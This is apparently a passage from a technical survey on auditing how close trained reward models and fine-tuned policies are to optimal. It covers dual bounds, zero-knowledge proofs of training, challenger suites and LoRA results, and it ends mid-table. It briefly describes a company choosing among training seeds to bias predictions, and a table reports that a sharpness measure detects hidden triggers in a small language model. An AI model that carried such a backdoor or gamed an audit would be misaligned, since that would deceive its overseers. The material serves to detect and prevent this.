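Suppose a reward model has a single feature, which is 1 for the longer response in a pair and 0 for the shorter. Judges compare four pairs and prefer the longer response in three, so $d_i=1$ three times and $d_i=-1$ once. The penalty is $\lambda=0.1$, and the company submits the weight 0.74.

With this weight, the model gives the longer response a 67.7% chance of winning, so $a_i=0.323$ for the three comparisons that the longer response won and $0.677$ for the one it lost.

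| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $0.75\log(1+e^{-0.74})+0.25\log(1+e^{0.74})+0.05\times0.74^2$ | 0.602471 |
| Gradient | $0.1\times0.74-0.75\times0.3230+0.25\times0.6770$ | 0.0010 |
| Optimality gap | at most $0.0010^2/0.2$ | 0.000005 |
| Distance to optimal weight | at most $0.0010/0.1$ | 0.01 |
| Dual bound | $0.629114-0.0730^2/0.2$ | 0.602466 |

With only one weight, we can check how tight the bounds are by finding the optimum directly. It is about 0.737, so the submitted weight is 0.003 away and its loss is 0.0000016 above the minimum. Both bounds are about three times too large because they use a curvature of 0.1, while the actual curvature near the optimum is 0.32. The dual bound is still useful with coarsely rounded multipliers. With 0.32 and 0.68, it falls to 0.6024, which still proves that the submitted weight's loss is within about 0.0001 of the minimum.

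Although the certificate is flawless, the model gives 0.74 points to whichever response is longer, even if the extra words are padding. The judges may have preferred the longer responses because they contained more useful information, but the model's one feature doesn't distinguish information from padding. Length bias is also a familiar problem in real reward models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the limitations of the Bradley–Terry approach.

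The lowest achievable loss depends on the class of models. Suppose that in all four comparisons the chosen response was factually correct and the rejected one was not, and the developer adds a feature for correctness. The best weights are now about 1.55 for correctness and 0.37 for length, and the loss drops from 0.60 to 0.30. The original model's loss was within 0.000005 of the best in its class, but twice what was achievable with the added feature. The new model still rewards length, because longer responses were usually the correct ones in these data and the penalty is smaller when correlated features share the weight.

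A better fit does not guarantee a more useful reward model either. In best-of-N selection, a common use of reward models, a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that higher accuracy on preference data need not improve this selection. Retraining the reward model on verified outputs from the policy itself made it better at selecting image captions but less accurate on the benchmark. An auditor who certified only the fit to the benchmark data could therefore favour the less useful model.

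### Missing or tiny penalties

Without the penalty, there may be no optimal weights. If the longer response had won all four comparisons and $\lambda$ were zero, the loss would be $\log(1+e^{-w})$, which keeps falling towards zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it. The same happens whenever the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some choice of weights ranks every comparison correctly. *CaCuTe* (2025), a paper on optimization methods, includes this as a lemma. Separable data are a realistic case for reward models, since with 2,000 comparisons and 2,048 features, some choice of weights will almost always get every comparison right.

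The auditor can still certify the loss on separable data because the tightest lower bound is zero, so a model with a loss of 0.01 is within 0.01 of it. The distance bound is meaningless in this case.

A very small penalty causes similar trouble. With a gradient of 0.001 and $\lambda=0.000001$, the bound on the gap is 0.5 and the bound on the distance is 1,000, which are both too large to be useful. The company would have to train the reward head until the gradient was much smaller. This usually takes little compute, since only the head needs more training.

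In general, it is harder to certify that a point is close to an optimum than that its loss is close to the minimum. Nemirovski, Onn and Rothblum (2010), in *Accuracy Certificates for Computational Problems with Convex Structure*, describe a family of smooth convex problems on a disc of radius 1 for which no algorithm can always stop after finitely many steps at a point guaranteed to be within 1/4 of an optimum, even if it learns every derivative at each point it visits. When a function is nearly flat around its lowest point, a tiny change in the function can move that point a long way. For the same family, an algorithm can guarantee a value close to the minimum in a few steps.

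Their *accuracy certificates* prove that a loss is close to the minimum without requiring strong convexity. The gradient at any point defines a straight line (or a plane, when there are several weights) that never rises above a convex loss function. The certificate consists of the points the algorithm visited, the gradients there, and non-negative coefficients, adding up to 1, for averaging the lines. In the length example, the loss slopes downwards by 0.0022 at 0.73 and upwards by 0.0010 at 0.74. Averaging the first line at 31% and the second at 69% gives a flat line at 0.602466. No weight can have a lower loss than this, so the submitted weight's loss is again within 0.000005 of the minimum. If the slopes do not cancel exactly, the checker needs a limit on the size of the weights to find the lowest point of the tilted average.

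Another solution is to add a small penalty for the audit. *Accuracy Certificates for Convex Optimization at Accelerated Rates via Primal-Dual Averaging* (Burns and Liang, 2026) shows how to choose one. Suppose the weights may have a length $\|w\|$ of at most 10, and the auditor wants a gap of at most 0.01 on the original loss. A penalty with $\lambda=0.0001$ adds at most 0.005 to the loss of any allowed model, so a duality gap of 0.005 on the penalized problem is enough. The paper also gives algorithms guaranteed to produce such certificates. Making the gap 100 times smaller takes roughly 100 times as many steps with the simpler methods and roughly 10 times as many with the accelerated method.

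### Rounding errors and trained features

Developers often train reward models at low precision. *CRISP* (2026), a reward model for judging cultural propriety, was trained in BF16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.74, the closest numbers it can represent are about 0.738 and 0.742. Rounding the weights does not invalidate the certificate if the auditor certifies the stored weights, since the bounds hold for any weights. Rounding during the check is riskier, because the computed gradient could be smaller than the true one. To guard against this, the auditor can add a proven limit on the rounding error to the gradient before squaring it. In the length example, allowing for an error of 0.001 raises the bound on the gap from 0.000005 to 0.00002.

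A more serious limitation is that many developers also train the features. The CRISP team trained the whole language model together with the linear head, which makes the loss non-convex. An auditor could still freeze the finished features and certify the head, but this would prove only that the head is the best one for those features.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into a part caused by its features and a part caused by the head fitted on top of them. In one experiment on synthetic data, the researchers updated the features and the reward together for ten rounds, and the loss caused by the features grew. A certificate for the head would not have shown this increase, because it takes the features as given.

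Other designs are convex only in part, or not at all. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) first adapts a language model to the task, then freezes it and trains five linear heads on 18,800 responses, so a certificate could cover only the training of the heads. It also uses a different loss, which compares each head's output with scores from two teacher models, and the auditor would first have to confirm that this loss is convex in the weights. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) has frozen features, but its head has about a million weights and a hidden layer, which makes the loss non-convex. The best linear head would still be a useful comparison for that model. A head with a hidden layer of this size can reproduce any linear head, so if the linear head had a lower loss on the same objective, that would prove the larger head was not optimal.

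### Proving closeness to the optimum instead of correct training

All of these checks require the auditor to see the data and the weights. If the company wants to keep them secret, it can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about data without revealing the data. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that stops it from changing the data later.

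The most obvious thing for the company to prove is that it ran the declared training algorithm. Garg, Goel and colleagues did this in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* for logistic regression on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about one second, producing the proof took about 70 minutes, and checking it took less than half a minute. The 70 minutes exclude a preparatory phase that they did not time. They argue that proofs for such simple models are still useful because developers often train small models on features from a large one. A reward model with frozen features is an example.

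Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, object that a process proof of this kind allows cheating. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, that depend on a starting number called the seed. A dishonest company could train the model with a thousand different seeds, pick the version whose errors suit it, and truthfully prove that it trained that version correctly.

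They tested this attack on logistic regression with five public tabular datasets on subjects such as income, bank marketing, heart disease and chess positions. Using 1,000 seeds, they could flip up to 13.5% of the predictions a reference model was reasonably confident about (probability below 45% or above 55%). The attack depends on training stopping early, because a strongly convex loss has only one optimum and the seed would have no influence if every run reached it.

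They propose an outcome proof instead. They call a model *ε-vicinal* if its weights are within ε of the optimal weights, and they use the bound $\|g\|/\lambda$ derived above to prove it. The company commits to the dataset and the weights, both sides agree on the loss, λ and ε, and the proof shows that $\|g\|/\lambda$ is at most ε. The proof doesn't use the seed or the number of training steps.

For logistic regression, an ε-vicinal model's predicted probability for an input $x$ differs from the optimal model's by at most $0.25\,\|x\|\,ε$. In the length example, the stated 67.7% is therefore within a quarter of a percentage point of the optimal model's prediction. To see how the guarantee works in practice, Tan and colleagues generated 1,000 random models within various distances of the optimum and counted the predictions that at least one of them flipped. The ranges below cover all five datasets.

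| Models compared | Confident predictions flipped | Borderline predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seeds | 1.5–13.5% | 43–49% |
| 1,000 models within 0.1 | 0.4–3.1% | 89–99.8% |
| 1,000 models within 0.05 | 0–0.3% | 51–70% |
| 1,000 models within 0.01 | 0% | 10–16% |

The choice of ε matters. At 0.1, a company would have more freedom over borderline cases than it gets from choosing a seed. The zero in the last row comes from random models, whereas a dishonest company would look for the worst one. The mathematical limit covers even the worst model, and Tan and colleagues found that at ε = 0.01 it kept the change in probability below 0.05 for most inputs, but not all.

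Most of the ε that Tan and colleagues could prove came from approximations in the proof, not from the models. Cryptographic proofs work with limited-precision numbers, so they used *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up. They also replaced the function σ with two simpler functions, one always below it and one always above. These two steps guarantee that the proved ε is never too small, but they added between 0.0066 and 0.0082 to it, mostly because the two functions follow σ only roughly. The proved values for logistic regression were between 0.0073 and 0.0084, although on one dataset ordinary arithmetic gave less than 0.00001. A more detailed approximation of σ would reduce the difference with modest extra computation.

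The circuit of elementary logical operations that the proof must cover was about 246 times smaller than the one needed to prove a whole training run of 1,000 passes over the data. Tan and colleagues estimate that Garg and colleagues' method would take about 145 hours on data similar to their heart disease dataset, roughly 30 times as long as their own method, though the two systems use different cryptography. Tan and colleagues' proofs took between 13 minutes and almost five hours and required the two sides to exchange between 4 and 203 gigabytes, whereas Garg and colleagues' whole proof was under 350 megabytes.

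None of these experiments used a language model, but the proof times grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of records times the number of features. If that continued, a proof that hides the data and the weights would take about ten hours for a reward head with 2,048 features and 30,000 comparisons, while a check that doesn't hide them takes about a second.

An auditor should also check how the company defines the penalty. Tan and colleagues add up the losses of all examples, while $F$ above averages them. With 30,000 examples, a λ of 0.1 in their version corresponds to about 0.000003 in the averaged one. The ratio $\|g\|/\lambda$ is the same in both versions, but combining a gradient from one with a λ from the other would make the bound wrong by a factor of 30,000.

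### Otti and private proofs of optimality

In *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs*, Angel, Blumberg and colleagues apply the same idea to more kinds of problems. Their tool, Otti, takes a program containing an optimization problem, uses an ordinary solver to find the answer, and produces a short zero-knowledge proof that the answer is optimal. The proof covers only the certificate check, so it doesn't need to reproduce the solver's work. On standard test problems, solving and proving together took about 40 times as long as solving alone for linear programs and 30 times as long for *semidefinite programs*, a broader class of convex problems.

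Otti also handles some models trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual method in machine learning, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch. For these models, the certificate requires the gradient to be zero on every example. A classifier that separates its training data perfectly can meet this requirement, provided the loss is exactly zero for examples it classifies correctly by a large enough margin.

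Checking that the gradient is zero on each comparison separately does not work for the reward models in this section. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient on an individual comparison never reaches zero unless the two responses have identical features. In the length example, three comparisons push the weight up and one pushes it down, and at the optimum their gradients and the penalty's gradient add up to zero. The proof therefore has to cover this sum, as in the method of Tan and colleagues.

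To save work, Otti can check a random sample of the examples. Checking half of them gives a 50% chance of catching a solution that fails on one example and a 99.9% chance of catching one that fails on ten. Angel and colleagues expect a solution that fails on only a few examples to be close to optimal, but they left the exact distance to future work. This is a coverage problem, because the auditor knows how likely the check is to miss a bad example but not how much harm that example could do.

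The largest classification dataset used to test Otti had 6,598 examples and 168 features. Training took 0.48 seconds, proving optimality for half of the examples took 18 seconds, and checking the proof took 1.34 seconds. Anyone with access to the data could retrain the model faster than they could check the proof, so for a model this small the benefit of Otti is privacy rather than speed.

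## Certifying deep reward models and adapters: the non-convex case

The certificates for a linear reward head work because its loss curves upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction. If the developer also trains the features, the loss no longer has this shape, and the optimality gap can be large even when the gradient is tiny.

### Flat curves far from the optimum

Yeganegi and colleagues analyse a toy model that multiplies several weights together. The correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. With ten weights all equal to 0.1, the output is $10^{-10}$ and the loss is almost exactly 0.5, although setting every weight to 1 would reduce it to zero. The slope in each weight is only about one billionth, because it contains the product of the other nine weights. With the linear head, a gradient of 0.001 proved that the loss was within 0.000005 of the minimum, but here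 the gradient is hundreds of thousands of times smaller and the loss is still about 0.5 above the minimum.

The loss curve would look flat too. By their formula, gradient descent with a step size of 1 needs roughly 12 million steps to double these weights, after which progress speeds up. An engineer who watched the first million steps would probably conclude that training had finished.

Deep networks rarely have a useful dual bound either, because computing one can be as hard as the training problem itself. Usually the only available lower bound on the loss is zero, which is too loose when judges disagree.

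### Building challengers

An auditor without a dual bound can still look for witnesses among alternative models, as Yeganegi and colleagues do. Training often involves randomness, such as switching off random parts of the network, so the loss the developer minimized may not have a single reproducible value. The auditor therefore starts by fixing a deterministic version of the objective. The auditor also names a reference model that any competent model should beat, and sets aside separate data for judging performance on the real task.

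Next, the auditor declares a suite of challenges before running any of them. The one that takes the least compute is to freeze the features and refit the head. For a reward model this is the convex problem again, so the auditor can find the best head and prove it optimal. Another challenge retrains one block of layers while the rest stay frozen. A third kind uses *waypoints*. The auditor resets a stretch of layers, trains it to reproduce the original network's values at the end of that stretch, and then trains the whole network from there. Intermediate targets can help a great deal. In the toy model, giving each weight its own target of 1 solves the problem in ten single-weight updates, although choosing those targets requires knowing the answer.

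Only the loss of the complete model counts as evidence. A rebuilt block can match its own target better and still increase that loss, because errors can grow as they pass through later layers.

A model is "red" if the reference model beats it, "yellow" if it matches the reference but a challenger beats it, and "green" if it passes the whole suite. If any required challenge fails to finish, the result is "inconclusive".

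The main experiment used small networks that remove noise from images, trained at five levels of numerical precision with three runs each. At 32 and 8 bits, the challengers found less than 0.003% room for improvement. At 4 bits, they found a median of 38.5%. Switching to the better models also improved results on held-out images in all nine low-precision runs.

A follow-up with five runs per level helped to explain the failures. All five 4-bit models passed after further ordinary training. Only one of the five 2-bit models did, but all five passed when training alternated between the head and the rest of the network. The 4-bit models had not finished training, while most of the 2-bit models had got stuck. A developer would want to know which of these had happened to a reward model.

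However, the audit took 0.60 hours on one GPU, compared with 0.54 hours for training. Yeganegi and colleagues suggest routinely running challenges that need little compute and saving the compute-heavy ones for important models.

### What a pass is worth

A model can pass because it is good or because the challenges are weak. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to know the largest optimality gap a model could have and still pass. Establishing that limit requires a proof of coverage, which shows that the challenges reach every kind of reducible error.

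Yeganegi and colleagues give such a proof for squared loss. Let $e$ be the list of the model's errors on $n$ examples, so that the loss is $J=\|e\|^2/2n$. For each challenge $r$, the auditor computes a matrix $Q_r$ that describes which errors it can reduce, and proves that it lowers the loss by at least $e^{T}Q_re/2n$. The best challenge does at least as well as any weighted average of them. If $Q$ is the averaged matrix, $c$ its smallest eigenvalue (its weakest effect in any direction) and $I$ the best improvement found, then

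$$I\;\ge\;\frac{e^{T}Qe}{2n}\;\ge\;cJ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad J-J^*\;\le\;J\;\le\;\frac{I}{c},$$

where $J^*$ is the lowest attainable loss.

Suppose a model has errors of 3 and 1 on two examples, for a loss of 2.5, and a perfect model exists, so the true gap is also 2.5. One challenge can remove the first error completely, and another can remove a tenth of the second squared error. The better challenge lowers the loss by 2.25. With equal weights on the challenges, the average effect is 0.5 on the first squared error and 0.05 on the second. Dividing 2.25 by the weaker effect gives a bound of 45, which is 18 times the true gap. Weighting the two effects by the squared errors gives 0.455 and a bound of 4.9, about twice the true gap, because most of this model's error is in the first example, where the challenges are strong.

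The same difference appeared in a test on ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. Yeganegi and colleagues trained it to copy the outputs of a teacher network from the same class, so they knew the lowest attainable loss was zero. They audited it on 24 images with ten outputs each, or 240 output directions. Eight challenges, each adjusting a different part of the network, covered all 240.

| Training epoch | True gap | Best improvement | Bound for the actual errors | Worst-case bound |
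|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6 | 1.89 | 168 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 3.68 | 38 | 33,000 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 3.23 | 20 | 46,000 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 1.78 | 11 | 42,000 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 0.64 | 5.8 | 19,000 |

The bound for the actual errors was between 1.74 and 3.02 times the true gap, and the worst-case bound between 480 and 6,449 times.

Neither bound would help an auditor in practice. Both are upper bounds on the loss $J$, which the auditor can measure directly. Since the loss cannot be negative, $J$ is already a valid and tighter bound on the gap. The ResNet-18 study is better read as showing that the coverage calculation works on a real nonlinear network.

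A coverage bound becomes useful when the lowest attainable loss is above zero, as it is when judges disagree. Yeganegi and colleagues have a version for this case, which they tested on a linear head with 65 weights and 256 images of handwritten digits. Challenges designed to cover every direction evenly gave bounds at most about 6 times the true gap, while a simpler suite gave bounds about 21,000 times the true gap. But a linear head with squared loss has an exact solution, so the bound is unnecessary there. For a deep network, the theorem requires facts that the auditor does not have about the optimal model's errors. It also does not cover the Bradley–Terry loss that most reward models use.

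### Passing forever without reaching the optimum

Yeganegi and colleagues use a network of two ReLU units to prove that, without coverage, no number of passed tests is enough. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is *dead* if this sum is negative for every training example. It then outputs zero on all of them, so its weights have zero gradient and training never changes them.

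A network with two units is trained on four examples, each with its own input feature and a target of 1. The first unit starts with weights of 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the first three features and a negative weight on the fourth. The second unit is dead. Training moves the first unit's three positive weights towards 1, so the first three predictions become correct. The fourth prediction stays at zero because neither unit responds to that example. The loss falls from 0.73 towards 0.125 but never below it, although the network could reach zero loss if the second unit responded to the fourth example.

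Now suppose the auditor's challenge is to freeze the two units and find the best possible output weights. At the start this gives a loss of 0.357, which becomes the target. Each time training reaches the target, the auditor repeats the challenge and gets a new one, first 0.268, then 0.229, then 0.206, and so on without end. Each target is exactly the best loss for the units at the moment it is set, and training reaches every one, yet the model's loss never gets below 0.125. Restarting the dead unit with a positive weight on the fourth feature would have exposed the problem immediately, but the suite did not include that challenge.

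Refitting the head of a reward model has the same limitation, since no head can use a feature that the network does not compute. However, a certified head and a witness together can prove that the features are keeping the loss high. In the earlier example with length as the only feature, the dual bound showed that no head could get the loss below 0.602. Adding a feature for factual correctness reduced it to 0.30. If both versions belong to the class under audit, this proves that the original features keep the loss at least 0.30 above the minimum for the class, without a dual bound for the whole class.

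### A two-sided bound for an adapter

For one kind of nonlinear model, Yeganegi and colleagues can compute a real dual bound. The developer freezes a large network, the backbone, and trains a small *adapter* that corrects its predictions. The adapter here is a single layer of ReLU units:

$$J=\frac12\Big\|y-\sum_{j}a_j(Zu_j)_+\Big\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\big(a_j^2+\|u_j\|^2\big)$$

The matrix $Z$ holds the backbone's features, with one row per example, and $y$ is the part of the targets that the backbone gets wrong. Unit $j$ has input weights $u_j$ and output weight $a_j$. The function $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

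The bound takes three steps.

1. Doubling $u_j$ and halving $a_j$ leaves a unit's output unchanged, so what matters is its strength $|a_j|\,\|u_j\|$. A unit of strength $s$ adds at least $\lambda s$ to the penalty, however the strength is split.
2. Choose any list of multipliers $\nu$, one per example. For any adapter output $z$, the squared-error term is at least $\nu^{T}(y-z)-\frac12\|\nu\|^2$.
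3. Suppose that $|\nu^{T}(Zv)_+|\le\lambda$ for every list of input weights $v$ of length 1. Then $\nu^{T}z$ is at most $\lambda$ times the total strength of the units, and the penalty cancels it.

What remains is a bound that holds for every adapter, of any width:

$$J\;\ge\;\nu^{T}y-\tfrac12\|\nu\|^2$$

Suppose there are two examples, each with its own feature, $y=(0,1)$ and $\lambda=0.5$. An adapter with no units has a loss of 0.5. The multipliers $(0,1)$ break the condition in the third step, because the left side is 1 for a unit that responds only to the second example. Their bound of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that an adapter with no units is optimal, even though it equals the loss. Halving the multipliers satisfies the condition and lowers the bound to 0.375. Adding that unit at half strength also lowers the loss to 0.375, so the gap is zero.

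If the multipliers pass the check, the auditor has a dual bound. If they fail, the unit that broke the condition can improve the adapter. But the check must consider every possible unit. An auditor who tried only units that respond to the first example would have accepted the false bound of 0.5.

Yeganegi and colleagues ran a complete check for adapters with only two independent features. With $n$ examples, the possible units fall into at most $2n$ groups, so the checker can examine every group in exact arithmetic. In one audit, the gap between the best adapter and the dual bound was 0.0000004. Across 36 random problems, the median relative gap was less than 0.01%.

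Their proof covers squared loss, but the argument extends to preference data. Combining it with the entropy identity from the convex case gives a dual bound on the Bradley–Terry loss of a ReLU head with the same penalty. For multipliers $a_i$ between 0 and 1, the bound is the average of $H(a_i)$, provided that for every $v$ of length 1

$$\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\Big[\big(v^{T}\phi(x_i,y_i^{c})\big)_+-\big(v^{T}\phi(x_i,y_i^{r})\big)_+\Big]\Big|\;\le\;\lambda.$$

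This method has been derived but not tested, and its condition is much harder to check with the thousands of features in a real reward model than with two.

### Exact convex versions of small networks

The difficulty comes from the number of *activation patterns*, the different ways a ReLU unit can be on for some examples and off for others. Once the pattern is fixed, the unit is a linear function. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, used this fact to turn the training of a two-layer ReLU network into a convex problem. They list every pattern the data allow and give each one its own linear model, with constraints that keep the model consistent with its pattern. If the original network is wide enough, the two problems have the same minimum, so an ordinary dual bound for the convex problem also applies to the network.

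With $n$ examples and $r$ independent features, there can be up to $2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$ patterns. For 30,000 examples, two features give at most 60,000 patterns, which is manageable. With ten features the limit is around $10^{35}$, and with 2,048 features it is more than $10^{3{,}000}$. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) states that the method takes polynomial time only if the number of independent features is fixed. One of the original experiments trained a small image network on just 195 pictures and used approximations of the convex problem.

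Later work extends the idea to other architectures. Networks that scan an image with small filters have fewer patterns, because each filter covers only a few pixels at a time. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) covers deeper networks, but the limit on the number of patterns also grows with the width of every earlier layer. Versions exist for transformers, the architecture behind language models, but they use a different penalty from the usual one, according to *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024). A certificate would then apply to a different objective from the one the developer optimized.

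A convex problem can also be hard to solve. Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, avoid listing patterns by writing the training of an infinitely wide network as a convex problem of moderate size. But one of its constraints is so hard to check that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They replace that constraint with a looser one that can be handled in polynomial time. Loosening a constraint cannot raise the minimum, so the result is a dual bound, and an auditor would want to know how tight it is. They tested this on classification tasks, not on reward models.

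Another shortcut is to use a random sample of the patterns. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) does this when training on preference data for language models, and cites results that the sampled problem has the same solution as the full one under mild conditions, or a negligibly different one. This is reassuring for a developer who wants a good model, but an auditor needs more, because leaving out patterns can only raise the minimum. A good solution to the sampled problem is therefore a possible witness, but its value is not a dual bound unless the auditor can confirm that the conditions hold. The false bound in the adapter example came from the same kind of omission.

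### When LoRA reaches a global minimum

Some researchers try to prove that a training method always ends at a global minimum. With such a proof, evidence that the developer ran the method would also be evidence that the trained model is at a global minimum. Yeganegi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of this kind by Shunta Akiyama for certain fully connected networks, but the proof assumes squared loss and activation functions that always slope upwards, which rules out ReLU.

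Results on low-rank adaptation (LoRA) are closer to how developers fine-tune language models. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable change $X=AB^{T}$, where $A$ and $B$ have $r$ columns each. The number $r$, called the *rank*, is often 4, 8 or 16. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a change of rank 8 has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, study the case where fine-tuning changes the model so little that its output is almost linear in the weights. They prove that a slightly perturbed version of the loss has no *spurious* local minima (low points that are not global minima) if the adapter's rank $r$ is large enough that $r(r+1)/2$ exceeds the number of examples times the number of outputs. A reward model has one output, so for 30,000 comparisons this guarantee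 would require a rank of at least 245, far above the usual values.

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, drop the assumption of near-linearity. They consider points where the loss is level and does not curve downwards in any direction, which is where gradient descent normally ends up. Under their assumptions, such a point is either a global minimum or a spurious solution with high rank and large weights. They describe the spurious case as failing "loudly", because it is easy to notice. They argue that LoRA training will probably avoid spurious solutions because it starts from $X=0$ and usually penalizes large weights.

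This test is appealing for an auditor because the size and rank of $X$ are easy to measure. The difficulty is that it assumes the best possible change itself has low rank, and that near this change the loss curves upwards along low-rank directions. Kim and colleagues checked these conditions on RoBERTa-base, a small language model they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The best change they found had rank 3 with a moderate penalty and rank 749 without one.

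They estimated the curvature from 1,000 random samples. The lowest value was positive at ranks 8, 16 and 32 but negative at rank 64, where the theorem no longer applies. The positive values do not prove that the condition holds, because it concerns the worst case, which random samples can miss. The condition also refers to the region around the optimum, whose location the auditor does not know. The theorem gives a good reason to expect LoRA training to work, but an auditor cannot yet use it to certify a particular reward model.

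### From training data to new data

Even a perfect certificate for a deep network would cover only its training loss. Suppose a large reward model memorizes every comparison, including those where a judge clicked the wrong button, and its loss falls to 0.01. Because the loss cannot go below zero, the model is certified to be within 0.01 of the optimum, as with separable data. Models that have memorized their data are therefore the easiest to certify. Developers often stop training early to avoid memorization, so a witness with a lower training loss may be a worse reward model than the audited one.

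The relevant quantity is the *generalization gap*, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data. Nobody can measure it exactly, and proven bounds on it are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying a substitute measure that tends to rise and fall with the gap.

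Their starting point is that models often generalize better when small changes to their weights barely affect the training loss. The usual measures of this *sharpness* look at a single point and average over the whole dataset. Directional sharpness instead tests how the model responds to a series of small disturbances:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples, for instance 16.
2. Estimate how much the loss on that batch could rise under a small change to the weights. In the simplest version this is $s=\rho\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient on the batch and $\rho$ the size of the change.
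3. Update the weights with one step of sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for flat regions.
4. Repeat five or ten times, and measure how much the logarithm of $s^2$ divided by the batch loss varies. A lower result suggests better generalization.

Small batches matter because gradients can cancel. If one example pushes a weight up and another pushes it down equally hard, the gradient over both is zero and the loss looks flat. A batch containing only one of them shows the nonzero gradient that the larger batch hides.

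Tan and colleagues trained a grid of 1,152 image classifiers and compared the measure with the difference between test and training loss. The rank correlation reached 0.90, against about 0.6 for older measures of sharpness. They then paired sound models with faulty ones with nearly the same test accuracy. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that the measure does not distinguish the two models, and a ratio near zero means that it separates them clearly.

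| Fault | Directional sharpness, sound ÷ faulty | Older sharpness measure, sound ÷ faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong labels | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Reliance on a coloured square that gave away the label | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Hidden trigger in an image classifier | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Hidden trigger in a small language model | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Memorized noise in a small language model | 0.08 | 0.66 |

These are large differences, but each row compares only one pair of models, and the language models had just four layers.

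The measure is also quick to compute. With access to the training data, it took 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, less time than computing accuracy on the test set. Tan and colleagues estimate that a zero-knowledge proof for the image network VGG-11 would take 89 minutes, compared with more than 13 years for a proof of the whole training run. They extrapolated both figures from an existing proof system.

Such a proof would show that the company computed the measure correctly for its model and dataset, but not that the model generalizes, because the link between the measure and generalization is empirical. There is no universal pass mark, so the auditor has to choose a threshold by testing similar models of known quality. The auditor should pick the random seed that selects the batches only after the company has committed to the final weights. With five batches of eight, the measure uses at most 40 examples,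 and a company that knew which ones in advance could tune its model to them.

The theory behind directional sharpness assumes that the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero. This is false for reward models when judges disagree, because the gradients of individual comparisons then conflict even at the optimum, as in the length example. The measure might therefore indicate a fault in training when the only cause is honest disagreement between judges. Tan and colleagues did not test it on preference data.

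## Certifying that a fine-tuned model is near the optimum for its reward

Deep reward models rarely have a useful dual bound. A fine-tuned language model is just as deep, but the KL-penalized objective depends on it only through the probabilities it gives to responses. If we treat those probabilities as the variables instead of the weights, the problem has an exact solution, and a short formula gives the best attainable value. The formula works however complicated the reward model is, because the reward model is fixed at this stage and only supplies scores.

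### A formula for the best attainable value

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Define

$$Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The policy $\pi^*$, called the *Gibbs policy*, is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

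Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference policy cancels:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is zero for identical policies and positive otherwise, so the best attainable value is $\beta\log Z$. The optimality gap of any policy is therefore exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy. Each prompt has its own $Z$, so the gap for a dataset is the average of the gaps for its prompts.

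In the toy case from the background section, two responses are equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0. So $Z=(e+1)/2$, and no policy can score above 0.6201. The policy that gave the better response 70% of the time scores 0.6177, which is within 0.003 of the best possible score.

The formula was known before language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) uses it to split fine-tuning into two problems. The modelling problem is to define a target distribution that describes the desired behaviour, and the inference problem is to get the language model close to it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes the target as the Gibbs policy above. A certificate for the optimality gap concerns only the inference problem.

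### The same adjusted reward for every response

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and $\beta=1$. The last column of the table is the *adjusted reward*, $R(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, for the audited policy.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Audited policy | Gibbs policy | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.215 | 0.916 |
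| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.777 |
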